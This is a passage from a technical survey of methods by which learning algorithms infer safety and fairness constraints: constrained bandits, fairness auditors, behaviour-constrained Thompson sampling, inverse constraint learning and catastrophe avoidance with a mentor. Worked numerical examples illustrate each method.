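*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the learner knows the rewards. Each test returns a noisy reward and a noisy cost for each of several constraints. The learner can eliminate an arm by showing that it breaks a limit or that it earns less than a permitted arm.

A learner can rule out an arm by showing either that it exceeds the limit or that it earns less than a permitted arm, and one way often takes far fewer tests than the other. Suppose the first of three arms is the best and clearly permitted. The second earns only 0.01 less but exceeds the limit by 0.5, and the third exceeds the limit by only 0.01 but earns 0.5 less. The number of tests grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, so a difference of 0.01 takes about 2,500 times as many tests as one of 0.5.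 The learner should therefore rule out the second arm for exceeding the limit and the third for its lower reward, after establishing that the first arm is permitted. The algorithm, BESIDE, balances these tasks by gradually tightening its tolerance for both kinds of error. The arm it returns may exceed a limit by a small amount chosen in advance.

Sometimes reward and constraints need separate tests. A laboratory looking for a potent drug measures potency, toxicity and solubility in different experiments. In *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025), the learner chooses which drug to test next and for which property. The number of tests may also be fixed, as in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025), so the learner can't keep testing until its confidence intervals are narrow enough.

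If the recommendation can be a mixture of arms, small errors in the estimated constraints matter more. Das and Basu (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints*, give an example with three arms whose mean rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The best plan plays only the first arm, which meets one of the constraints with no slack. An error of 0.005 in that constraint can change the best plan, and the number of samples needed rises to the order of 40,000. The change in the plan can be tiny. If the first arm's cost rises from 0 to 0.005, the best plan gives about 1.6% of rounds to the second arm and loses about 0.003 in reward.

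Das and Basu therefore accept any permitted mixture whose reward is within a chosen distance of the best. Their first algorithm, LATS, needs at most about 1 + s times as many samples as a similar method that knows the constraints, where s is the largest slack at the best mixture divided by the smallest. The guarantee weakens as any constraint gets close to holding exactly, and gives no finite bound when one does. Their second algorithm, LAGEX, avoids this factor. As the permitted error probability goes to zero, it needs no more samples than the best method that knows the constraints, partly because every pull gives information about the constraints along with the reward, so the learner doesn't need separate samples to learn them.

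### A regulator who names unfair pairs

Some rules are hard to state as a limit on each action because they concern how people are treated relative to one another. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar treatment. To apply it, a lender needs a measure of how similar two applicants are for the purpose of a loan. Such measures are still rarely available, according to *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026).

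Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, asked whether a learner can follow the rule without being told the measure. In each round, k people apply for something, such as a loan, and the learner chooses one of them by lottery. It sees each person's features, but it has to learn how they affect the expected reward. If D(i, j) is the distance between applicants i and j, and p_i and p_j are their chances, the lottery is fair when

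|p_i − p_j| ≤ D(i, j) for every pair.

Two people at distance zero must get the same chance. The distance may conflict with profit, for example if it leaves out age even though age helps to predict repayment.

In Gillen and colleagues' model, a regulator looks at each lottery and names every pair of people whose chances differ too much, but doesn't say by how much. They had in mind an official who recognises unfair treatment on sight but couldn't write down a formula for it.

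Suppose Ann and Ben apply for one loan, with expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, and the distance between them is 0.2. The best fair lottery gives Ann a chance of 0.6 and Ben 0.4. If the learner assumes a distance of 0.5, it gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The regulator objects, so the learner knows that the distance is below 0.5. If it assumes 0.1, it gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The regulator does not object, so the distance must be at least 0.1. The learner can therefore use each lottery to check whether the distance is at least the value it assumed.

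### Why optimism learns the limit slowly

An optimistic learner would assume the largest distance that fits the evidence, since that permits the highest reward. It starts at 1 and gives Ann the loan for certain. The regulator objects, but the learner learns only that the distance is below 1. If it lowers its assumption by 0.01 after each objection, it treats Ben unfairly about 80 times before it reaches 0.2.

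It is faster to assume a distance in the middle of the remaining range. If the first guess is 0.5, seven rounds are enough to place the distance between 0.195 and 0.203, and the regulator objects in only four of them. But guesses below the true distance lose some reward. The usual proof of low regret doesn't apply to these guesses, because it requires each guess to be either at least as profitable as the truth or refuted by the evidence.

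Gillen and colleagues' algorithm uses optimistic estimates for the unknown rewards and a form of binary search for the unknown distances. New people apply in every round, so the learner has to find a rule for computing distances rather than a single number. Gillen and colleagues assume the rule is a Mahalanobis distance, which applies a fixed set of weights to the differences between two people's features. If age has a weight of zero, two people who differ only in age are at distance zero. With d features, the squared distance is a weighted sum with d² unknown weights.

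The proof shows that the search also keeps regret low. A guess at the distance that is far too small reduces the learner's reward only if it restricts the lottery. When it does, the regulator's silence shows that the guess was not too large, and the search makes progress. When it doesn't, silence is uninformative, but the error doesn't reduce the reward.

Ignoring constants and the scale of the distance, the two guarantees are

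- regret of order k²d²·log(kdT) + d√T·log T
- at most on the order of k²d²·log(d/ε) pairs treated unfairly by more than ε.

The first bound requires ε to be about 1/(k³T). With two applicants per round and three features, the second bound then allows about 450 unfairly treated pairs in 10,000 rounds and about 610 in a million. With ten applicants and ten features, it allows about 184,000 pairs in 10,000 rounds, an average of about 18 of the 45 pairs per round. The guarantee is therefore useful for small problems or very long runs.

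The growth with T is slow because this regulator never makes a mistake, so each answer lets the learner rule out a large part of the remaining possibilities. If the answers were noisy, the learner would have to ask about the same thing repeatedly. Chen and colleagues proved that a learner of an unknown limit must have regret or total violation of order √T, but their result concerns noisy readings.

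The rule compares only people who apply in the same round, so turning someone down for a loan on Monday and approving someone just like them on Tuesday doesn't violate it. Gillen and colleagues note that if the rule also covered people in different rounds, no learner could keep both regret and violations growing more slowly than T.

### Auditors who follow no formula

People's sense of who is similar may not fit a Mahalanobis distance or any other simple formula. Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2022), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, assume only that the distance is never negative and is the same in both directions, and they allow it to change from round to round. Their auditor also has less work, needing to name only one unfair pair, however many there are.

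The learner in this model scores every applicant, for example by the probability that they will repay, and later sees which applicants should have scored highly. It never tries to estimate the distances. Suppose it scores Ann 0.8 and Ben 0.4, and the auditor objects. The learner adds many copies of Ann to its training data, labelled as people who won't repay, and the same number of copies of Ben, labelled as people who will. It then runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the enlarged data, which pushes the two scores closer together.

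There must be enough copies to outweigh any accuracy gained from the unfair scores, which is at most k correct predictions per round when there are k applicants. If the auditor reports only differences that exceed the permitted amount by at least ε, then (k + 1)/ε copies of each person are enough. For four applicants and ε = 0.1, that is 50 copies of Ann and 50 of Ben.

Both regret and the number of rounds with a violation are then of order √T, but the bound on violations needs an extra assumption. An earlier version of the paper omitted this assumption, and Bechavod and colleagues later corrected the proof. The learner may have negative regret because its comparator is a single policy that must be fair in every round, while the learner can use a policy that is fair to the current applicants but would be unfair to others. If this makes the learner more accurate than the comparator in rounds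 without objections, the gain can offset many violations in other rounds. The corrected theorem assumes that the learner has no such advantage, which Bechavod and colleagues consider plausible when the applicants in different rounds are similar.

The bounds are also loose. With four applicants, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 candidate prediction rules, the bound on violations over 10,000 rounds is greater than 10,000. Over a million rounds, it allows violations in about 14% of them.

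### Auditors who disagree

Reasonable people disagree about what is fair, so a lender may prefer a panel of auditors to a single one. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) allows any rule for combining the panel's objections in which an additional objection never cancels a reported violation. Majority voting and giving one member a veto both qualify, but reporting a violation only when exactly one auditor objects does not.

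Suppose five auditors would tolerate differences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 between Ann's score and Ben's. If the actual difference is 0.35, the three strictest auditors object. Under majority voting, the panel reports a violation whenever the difference exceeds 0.3, as the third auditor would alone. If four objections are necessary, the panel acts like the fourth auditor. Bechavod proves that for any pair of people, the panel either decides like one fixed member, objects to every difference, or objects to none. A method that works with one auditor whose tolerated differences follow no formula therefore also works with a panel.

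The decisive member can be a different person for each pair, so the panel's combined judgement may be inconsistent. Suppose one auditor thinks that Ann and Ben are alike and Carl is different, a second thinks that Ben and Carl are alike and Ann is different, and a third thinks that all three are alike. A majority then holds that Ann must be treated like Ben, and Ben like Carl, but that Ann and Carl may be treated differently. If Ann, Ben and Carl all apply in the same round, the learner must treat them all the same to satisfy the first two verdicts, even though only the third auditor thinks they are all alike.

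Panels also create more work. If each auditor names only one unfair pair, a pair that most of them object to may go unreported because they named others. Auditors without a veto therefore have to judge every pair, which means 190 verdicts each for 20 applicants.

Bechavod also addresses negative regret by adjusting the weight on fairness from round to round instead of fixing it in advance. The resulting bounds are of order √T for regret and T^(3/4) for violations, or about 1,000 and 32,000 over a million rounds. The learner can trade one for the other, for instance by accepting a regret of about 16,000 to reduce violations to about 8,000.

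These figures assume that the learner eventually sees how every applicant turns out. But a lender sees repayments only from people who got a loan, and a college sees grades only from students it admitted. The learner therefore has to explore by accepting some people it expects to fail, or it may never find out that it has underestimated a group. With feedback only on accepted people, Bechavod gets regret of order T^(2/3) and violations of order T^(5/6), or about 10,000 and 100,000 over a million rounds.

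### What each kind of answer reveals

To compare the kinds of feedback, suppose Ann, Ben and Carl have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The differences are 0.3 between Ann and Ben, 0.5 between Ann and Carl, and 0.2 between Ben and Carl, and only the difference between Ann and Ben is unfair.

| Overseer's answer | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|
| A number: "Ann and Ben may differ by 0.25" | Their distance is 0.25, up to any error in the answer |
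| Yes or no: "Ann and Ben differ too much" | Their distance is below 0.3 |
| A complete list of unfair pairs: Ann and Ben | Their distance is below 0.3, Ann and Carl's is at least 0.5, and Ben and Carl's is at least 0.2 |
| One unfair pair: Ann and Ben | Their distance is below 0.3, and the other pairs may or may not be unfair |
| "Something here is unfair" | At least one of the three differences is too large |

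Numerical answers give the most information, but people may not be able to provide them. Bechavod and colleagues doubt that many people could precisely quantify how similar two applicants are. Gillen and colleagues leave learning from the last kind of answer in the table as an open problem.

How much a yes-or-no answer reveals depends on how people respond near the limit. In the driving test, Lindner and colleagues scaled costs to lie between −1 and 1, with the limit at 0, and assumed that the probability of an objection rises steadily with the cost. At a cost of 0.1, just over the limit, 55% of answers are objections, and it takes about 400 answers to tell this from an even split at two standard errors. A single numeric reading of the cost would distinguish it from the limit equally well if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, as in their synthetic tests.

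If a person always objects to arms above the limit and never to arms below it, one answer settles whether an arm is permitted. But the answer no longer shows how far the arm is from the limit, because the person objects just as firmly to a small excess as to a large one. ACOL would treat an arm barely over the limit as if it were far above it. Because ACOL also uses each answer to estimate the costs of other arms, those estimates could be wrong too. Interpreting the answers therefore requires knowing whether the person answers inconsistently near the limit.

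Another drawback of flags is that they apply only to what the learner did. Bechavod points out that if the learner scores two people 0.8 and 0.4 and the auditor objects, the objection doesn't show whether a smaller difference would have been acceptable. The learner has to test a smaller difference on real applicants, whereas a manufacturer can test another controller in a simulator.

An overseer's silence is informative only if the overseer misses no violations. Suppose the regulator overlooks the difference of 0.5 between Ann and Ben in the first lottery. A learner that uses binary search concludes that the distance is at least 0.5, although it is 0.2. From then on it searches only above 0.5 and treats Ben unfairly, however often the regulator objects. The copying method of Bechavod and colleagues is less vulnerable to missed violations because it changes the training data only when an auditor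 objects. If the auditor misses a violation, the learner misses one correction but can still learn from the next objection.

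## Can limits be learned from examples of acceptable behaviour?

A regulator who flags unfair pairs has to keep watching while the learner runs, and many overseers can't do that. For example, a parent who sets up a film account for a child may review some titles at the start but won't check every later recommendation. The learner then has to work out the rule from those examples and apply it without further help.

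### Lessons first, then no feedback

*Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) models learning limits from examples as a "behavior constrained" contextual bandit. In each of N teaching rounds, the learner sees a context and chooses an arm, and a teacher tells it whether that choice is allowed. In the T deployment rounds that follow, the learner sees rewards but is no longer told whether its choices are allowed.

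In the model, both reward and permission are weighted sums of the context's features, with separate weights for each arm. The algorithm is called Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling.

1. During teaching, choose arms by Thompson sampling or at random, and estimate each arm's permission weights from the teacher's answers.
2. In each round of deployment, draw plausible reward weights and plausible permission weights for every arm from the distributions around the current estimates.
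3. Apply both sets of weights to the context to get a predicted reward and a predicted permission for each arm.
4. Play the arm with the highest value of σ × reward + (1 − σ) × permission.
5. Observe the reward and update the reward weights only.

The designer chooses σ between 0 and 1. At 0 the learner follows only the taught rule, and at 1 it ignores the rule. Balakrishnan and colleagues write in one place that the learner should minimise the teacher's signal, but the score in step 4 makes sense only if a high signal means "allowed". Their demonstration paper, *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (2018), confirms that the learner should maximise both numbers.

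A drawback of step 2 is that no observation during deployment narrows the distribution of the permission weights. It stays as wide as it was after the teaching phase, so the learner runs the same risk of breaking the rule in round 50,000 as in round 1.

### Films and warfarin

The film experiment used ratings from MovieLens, a public data set. Balakrishnan and colleagues took the 100 most active users and the 1,000 most rated films, and filled in missing ratings with predictions. Each round presents a film, and the learner decides which user to recommend it to, so the users are the arms and the film's genres are the context. The data contain no parental rules, so Balakrishnan and colleagues made some up by assigning users ages at random from census figures and drawing up a table of which genres each age band may see. One unsuitable genre rules out a film. The teaching phase used 200 films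 that didn't appear in deployment.

The next table gives the results for 50,000 teaching examples and 50,000 rounds of deployment, averaged over five runs. Regret is per round, measured against the choice with the highest reward, even if the rule forbids it.

| σ | Regret, Thompson teaching | Violations | Regret, random teaching | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.288 | 322 | 0.289 | 1 |
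| 0.25 | 0.242 | 349 | 0.245 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.224 | 525 | 0.205 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 0.212 | 2,198 | 0.183 | 2,582 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 23,390 | about 0.18 | 27,541 |
| Rule known in advance | 0.220 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |

When the teaching examples came from Thompson sampling, 0.7% of recommendations broke the rule at σ = 0.25, and 47% did at σ = 1. Random examples taught the rule much better, which surprised Balakrishnan and colleagues. At σ = 0.25, increasing the number of random examples from 5,000 to 100,000 reduced violations from 258 to none. The same increase with Thompson sampling reduced them only from 572 to 542, though there were fewer violations at intermediate numbers of examples.

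This is probably because Thompson sampling looks for permitted choices, so once it has found a few users who may see a type of film, it keeps choosing them. It then collects little data on the other users, so their distributions stay wide and an occasional chance draw makes a forbidden user look permitted. A learner that has to obey a rule later must learn where the rule applies, including for arms it had no reason to choose during teaching.

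With 100,000 random examples and σ = 0.25, the learner never broke the rule and had a regret of 0.222, against 0.229 for a learner that was given the rule. This difference may well be chance, though Balakrishnan and colleagues count it as outperforming the informed learner. The informed learner doesn't use the teaching examples, yet its regret still varied between 0.207 and 0.229 across their results.

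The second experiment concerned warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely between patients. The context has 39 features, such as age, sex and other medication, and the arms are a low, medium or high dose, or none. Balakrishnan and colleagues gave patients two invented features at random and ruled that anyone with both must not get the drug. The learner earns reward only for the correct dose, so obeying this rule always reduces its reward. With 50,000 examples and σ = 0.25, its regret was similar to that of a learner that knew the rule, but it made about 1,500 violations in 20,000 rounds, or 7.5%, roughly ten times the rate in the film test. For the other settings, the paper reports nearly 20,000 violations, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that covers only patients with both features.

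### A weight on permission is a price

The steep rise in violations at high σ follows from the scoring rule. Suppose the learner's estimates are exact, so a permitted arm has permission 1 and a forbidden arm has permission 0. Let the permitted arm's reward be r and the forbidden arm's reward r + D. Their scores are

- permitted arm: σr + (1 − σ)
- forbidden arm: σ(r + D).

The forbidden arm wins when σD > 1 − σ, which is the same as

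σ > 1/(1 + D).

Dividing the score by σ shows that the learner maximises reward plus (1 − σ)/σ times permission. It therefore breaks the rule whenever doing so raises reward by more than a fixed threshold of (1 − σ)/σ. The threshold is 3 at σ = 0.25, 1 at σ = 0.5, one third at σ = 0.75 and about 0.11 at σ = 0.9.

Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so D is at most 1 and no gain in reward can outweigh the penalty for a violation while σ is below 0.5. With exact estimates, the weighted sum would then work as a prohibition. But if someone later scored films from one to five stars without rescaling, D could be as large as 4, and the gain could outweigh the penalty once σ passed 0.2. Errors in the estimates also lower this threshold. If the learner predicts a permission of 0.7 for the permitted arm and 0.4 for the forbidden one, the threshold is 0.3/(0.3 + D). For D = 0.5 that is 0.375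 instead of 0.667.

Primal-dual methods for budgets raise the penalty when the learner overspends. Here the penalty can't be adjusted, because the learner isn't told when it violates a limit. A learner could instead use the same teaching data to discard every arm whose estimated permission is too low, then choose the remaining arm with the best reward. It would need a cut-off and a fallback for when no arm passes, but a large reward could no longer make up for low estimated permission.

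### What the regret bounds compare

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove two bounds on regret. One compares the learner with the policy that would earn the most reward if there were no rule. This bound has a learning term of order T^((1+z)/2), where z is a setting of the algorithm between 0 and 1, and a term proportional to (1 − σ)·T. The second term reflects how far the taught rule leads the learner away from the most rewarding choices. If obeying a rule lowers reward, any learner that obeys it has such a loss, even if it knows every mean reward, so this kind of regret mostly measures how much the rule reduces reward.

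The other bound changes the comparator to a policy that maximises a weighted sum of true reward and true permission, with its own weight σ*. The term proportional to T disappears, and regret grows more slowly than both T and N. But low regret against this comparator does not limit violations, because the comparator can break the rule too. If σ* is 0.9, for example, it picks a forbidden arm whenever that arm's reward is over 0.11 higher than the best permitted arm's.

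This bound also seems to leave out the errors that remain after teaching. A learner that gets a single example and then follows only the taught rule (σ = 0) never improves, so its regret should grow in proportion to T, whatever it discovers about rewards. A sound guarantee would need a term for the rule's remaining error multiplied by the number of deployment rounds.

### Switching between two policies

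*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) presents this bandit as an example of a bottom-up approach to ethics, in which a machine learns right and wrong from cases. The paper leaves open how to weigh ethical rules against preferences. It also points to an extension for multi-step tasks, which *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) tests on the video game Pac-Man.

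The player steers a character through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. After eating a special capsule, the character can eat ghosts for a while and earns 200 points for each. The unstated rule in the experiment was not to eat them. The learner saw 100 demonstrations from a program that avoided eating ghosts but moved at random 3% of the time to imitate human error.

Noothigattu and colleagues first trained a policy on the game's points. They then inferred a second set of rewards from the demonstrations using inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding rewards that would explain observed behaviour. The inferred rewards included a heavy penalty for eating a ghost. The policy trained on them averaged 1,269 points and 0.03 ghosts eaten per game, while the policy trained on points averaged 1,676 points. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370.

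A contextual bandit, called the orchestrator, then chooses at each step which of the two policies makes the next move. Its context is the distance to the nearest ghost that can be eaten. Its reward is a weighted sum of game points and inferred rewards, including what each policy is expected to earn later, with weight λ on the inferred rewards. For moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to use the points policy until the character ate a capsule, switch to the demonstrated policy while ghosts were edible, then switch back. An observer can see which policy is in control at every step.

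The orchestrator still treats a violation as a finite penalty that reward can outweigh. With λ at 0.215 or less, the character ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. The inferred penalty is about 930 points on the game's scale, so counting only immediate effects, eating a 200-point ghost stops being worthwhile at λ = 200/(200 + 930), or about 0.18. A designer who didn't know the penalty would have to find the threshold by trial.

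In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) object that this method doesn't describe the rule separately, so the learner can't apply the rule in a new setting. They add that switching between two finished policies may miss behaviour that serves both aims better.

### Inferring a rule from rewards the expert passed up

Inverse constraint learning aims to recover the rule itself, mainly from what an expert (the person or program giving the demonstrations) chose not to do. If the rewards are known to the learner and the expert passes up a higher-reward option, something other than reward must have ruled that option out.

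*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the usual procedure with an expert who takes a detour across a grid.

1. Find the best route under the constraints inferred so far. At first there are none, so the route is direct.
2. Compare it with the expert's route, and mark squares that only the learner's route crosses as forbidden.
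3. Find the best route that avoids those squares, and repeat until it matches the expert's.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turn this into a game between a policy and a constraint. The learner starts with a set of candidate cost functions and looks for the policy π that solves

maximise reward(π), subject to cost(π) ≤ cost(expert) for every candidate cost function.

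With enough computation, the learned policy provably earns at least as much reward as the expert, and its true cost exceeds the expert's by at most a small amount. This holds even if the expert is not optimal and the learner never identifies the true constraint.

If the candidate costs include a separate one for each action, the policy can't take any action more often than the expert does. Since its probabilities must add up to one, it then has to copy the expert exactly. To do anything new, the learner needs some prior idea of what rules can look like.

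### Why one task is not enough

Suppose a learner watches a doctor choose among five treatments, A to E, under a rule the learner doesn't know. A and D often cause side effects, and A and E are expensive. The learner knows the recovery rates below and assumes that the doctor always gives the most effective treatment the rule permits and that the rule is the same for every patient.

| Patients | A | B | C | D | E | Doctor gives | Conclusion |
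|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | B | B permitted, A forbidden |
| Group 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | E | E permitted, D forbidden |
| Group 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | C | C permitted |

After group 1, the learner can't tell whether C, D or E is forbidden, because the doctor would have preferred B to them even if they were allowed. Eight lists of forbidden treatments fit the evidence. The rule might ban only A, or everything except B. It might also concern side effects or price, since A has bad side effects and a high price. Group 2 rules out price, because the doctor gives expensive E and passes up cheap D. Two lists remain, and group 3 leaves only the one that bans A and D.

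In a contextual bandit, each context with its own rewards can serve as a new task. New tasks help us learn the limits only if they make some untested option attractive, so a thousand more patients like those in group 1 would add nothing.

When several sets of prohibitions could explain the examples, a learner can assume the smallest one or forbid everything it hasn't seen. Kim and colleagues found that earlier methods tended to forbid what they hadn't seen. These methods often train a policy that is partly random, so it occasionally tries every option. The learned constraint then fits the examples better if it forbids every option the expert didn't take, including harmless ones.

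Kim and colleagues describe a concurrent method by Lindner and others that is deliberately cautious in this way. The learner may play only mixtures of behaviours that experts have demonstrated. If every policy in a mixture respects a limit on expected cost, the mixture does too, so the learner doesn't need to know what reward the experts were pursuing. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner may do very badly on a new task, since it can only repeat old behaviour.

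Kim and colleagues give a condition for identifying the constraint's cost function completely, up to its scale. It requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. Each policy must be optimal for its task, be restricted by the constraint, and not be a mixture of the others. In a maze with 100 squares and four moves, this means 400 suitable tasks.

They also prove a weaker guarantee for tasks drawn at random from a fixed population. On average, the learner then does nearly as well as the expert on new tasks, in both reward and cost, without identifying the constraint everywhere. For single-step decisions with 1,000 candidate constraints, an error of 0.1 in estimating each candidate and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee requires about 4,000 tasks, ignoring constants.

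Kim and colleagues showed a learner expert routes to ten different goals in a maze. The simulated four-legged robot could walk through the walls, but the rule was to go round them. A network trained on one goal learned walls that didn't exist, which would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training a separate network for each goal and combining their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten goals recovered most of the real walls.

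If each demonstration takes an expert's time, the learner can choose which tasks the expert demonstrates. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that picks the start and goal positions for which the expert's route should most reduce uncertainty about the constraint. In the example, it would choose group 3 for the doctor to treat, rather than more patients like group 1.

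### Soft constraints: penalties and averages

Experts sometimes break rules for good reasons, as when a driver speeds in an emergency. Glazier and colleagues therefore learn a penalty for each violation instead of a prohibition. They assume that experts choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward minus its penalty, so experts choose better options more often but not always. They then select the penalties that make the demonstrations most likely.

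For example, suppose a doctor chooses only between A, with a reward of 0.9, and B, with 0.6, and gives A to 20% of patients. If only B is free of a penalty, the model requires

ln(0.2/0.8) = (0.9 − penalty) − 0.6,

so the penalty for A is about 1.69. The answer depends on how consistent the doctor is. If the model multiplies all rewards and penalties by five, which describes someone who makes fewer mistakes, the same 20% implies a penalty of only 0.58. A learner that misjudges the expert's consistency will misjudge how serious a violation is.

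Glazier and colleagues tested their method on small grids where a move failed 10% of the time. With 100 demonstrations and a suitable threshold, it almost never reported a constraint that wasn't there. They didn't count the constraints it missed, because demonstrations can't reveal a blocked square that no sensible route would cross anyway. Penalties learned on one grid also helped the learner improve faster and end with a higher reward on a grid with a different layout.

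*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) uses "soft" in another sense, for a limit on average cost. Its example is a limit of three units of energy, which may apply to every trip or to the average over all trips. Suppose an expert's trips use two, three and four units, which fits both an average limit of three and a strict limit of four per trip. If two later trips use five units and one unit, the average is still three, but the strict limit of four is ruled out. Examples can thus help to distinguish an average limit from a strict one, but only if some task gives the expert a reason to exceed the strict limit.

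The algorithm alternates between finding the best policy under the current cost function and changing that function. Each change raises the cost of the policies found so far while keeping the expert's average cost within a fixed limit. The limit can be fixed without loss of generality, because doubling both the cost and the limit leaves the constraint unchanged.

### When the learner doesn't know what the expert wants

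Most of these methods assume that the learner knows the reward. Otherwise it can't tell whether the doctor avoids A because of a rule or because he or she doesn't value what A achieves. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) weakens this assumption. Its learner infers one overall reward from the demonstrations, attributes as much of it as possible to the task, and treats the remainder as the constraint.

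In one test, a robot carried objects on a tray without tilting them more than 15 degrees. The designers let the description of the task depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal, so anything about tilting had to go into the constraint. Across the simulations, the learned constraints gave success rates up to 72% higher than the next best method in new situations. But the designers' choice of features had already separated the task from the constraint.

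The expert may also have been unable to do better. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers people who know the task but control the robot through an interface that restricts its movements, so their demonstrations take indirect routes. A learner that treats every missed reward as evidence of a rule would infer that direct routes are banned. The paper's method learns which situations bring the robot closer to the goal, without copying the expert's actions, and lets the robot look for shorter routes. Shortening the route would be dangerous if the expert had taken the detour to protect someone. The demonstrations look the same in both cases, so the learner needs another source of information about why the expert took the detour.

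### Learning from safe examples alone

Many inverse constraint learning methods need more than demonstrations. To find out which rewarding behaviour the expert avoided, they let a policy try actions that may break the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this risk by working out the alternatives in a model.

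Methods that learn limits from examples rely on the fact that an expert who stops short of a higher reward is probably at a limit. In the one-drug example, where a larger dose always does more good, a doctor who never gives more than 0.5 reveals the limit at once. After 400 readings, a cautious learner without examples could confirm only that doses up to 0.44 were within the limit. The examples reduce the number of readings needed only if the doctor already knows the limit.

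In the general version, the learner fits a model of how the system responds to actions, using only the safe demonstrations. It then generates small changes to the expert's behaviour that the model predicts would earn more reward, and treats these as examples of forbidden behaviour. A neural network learns a cost function from these examples and the demonstrations. In simulations of several robotic systems, Zhang and colleagues' method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that learn from fixed data, and the resulting behaviour was safer. It also used less data, none of it unsafe. However, the method will also forbid improvements that the expert merely overlooked and changes whose predicted gains aren't real.

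A learner also has to decide how to act where it has no examples. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, trace two opposite errors to methods that judge a whole sequence of actions by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is safe. Twenty steps that are each 95% likely to be safe get a joint score of only 36%, so the learner avoids them. Yet a step that has a 50% chance of being unsafe may still look attractive if its reward is large enough.

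The SafeQIL algorithm estimates how closely a state resembles the demonstrated ones and replaces the task reward with a penalty where the resemblance is low, without trying to recover the constraint. It also discourages the learner from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the expert's action in the nearest familiar one. Actions that lead back to familiar states keep some value, so the learner can recover after a wrong step. Training still involves acting in the environment, so the learner may enter unsafe states.

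Some rules, such as washing one's hands between patients, depend on the order of events, so they can't be stated as a penalty on single states or actions. *ILCL* (2025) therefore learns constraints as logical formulas about time and tests them in new, randomly generated environments. It counts a run as a violation if the learner breaks the true rule at any moment.

Even when the expert follows a simple rule, the learner may recover a different one. A car speeding toward a wall can be too close to stop before it hits, and experts avoid that state as carefully as the crash itself. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) builds on a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal method learns exactly the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, which is larger than the set of failures. This set depends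 on the car as well as the rule, so a learner that reused it for a car with weaker brakes would react too late.

Yang and Sibai use the learned set to train safety filters, programs that override a controller only when its next action would lead into danger. In four simulations, including a car and a quadrotor drone, their filters outperformed two earlier methods and did about as well as filters trained on the true safety labels. If the expert takes detours that aren't needed for safety, the filter becomes too cautious, because the learner labels as dangerous the states that the expert skipped.

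## What if a single violation cannot be undone?

Most of the guarantees so far let violations accumulate, as long as the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds. That is not good enough if a single violation could cause an explosion at a chemical plant. An auditor who objects after the violation would also be too late to prevent the explosion.

### Why a low average risk is not enough

Suppose a program controls a valve at the plant and makes 10,000 decisions, each with a 1% risk of an explosion. The risks add up to 100, which is √T, so by the usual standard the program does well. But the chance of getting through all 10,000 decisions without an explosion is 0.99^10,000, or less than one in 10^43. With a risk of one in 10,000 per decision, the chance is only 37%. For a 99% chance, the risk per decision has to be about one in a million, as in the earlier dosing example, and the risks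 then add up to 0.01.

The total added risk therefore has to approach zero as the horizon grows, which is much stronger than requiring the average to fall. Risk already taken can't be undone, so a learner with a longer horizon has to be more careful from the start.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) built a model around this requirement in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round the learner sees an input, such as the pressure in a tank, and chooses an action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs from all rounds, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

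The learner never observes the payoffs. A plant operator can see whether the tank exploded, but not whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a million. Instead, the learner has a human mentor who can show it what they would do with the current input. Regret is the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of the learner's. If the mentor's payoff is 0.99999 in each of 1,000 rounds and the learner's is 0.9999, their chances of avoiding catastrophe are 99.0% and 90.5%, so the regret is 0.085.

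As T grows, the learner's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help should both go to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but matching a mentor who will probably cause a catastrophe is worth little. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it.

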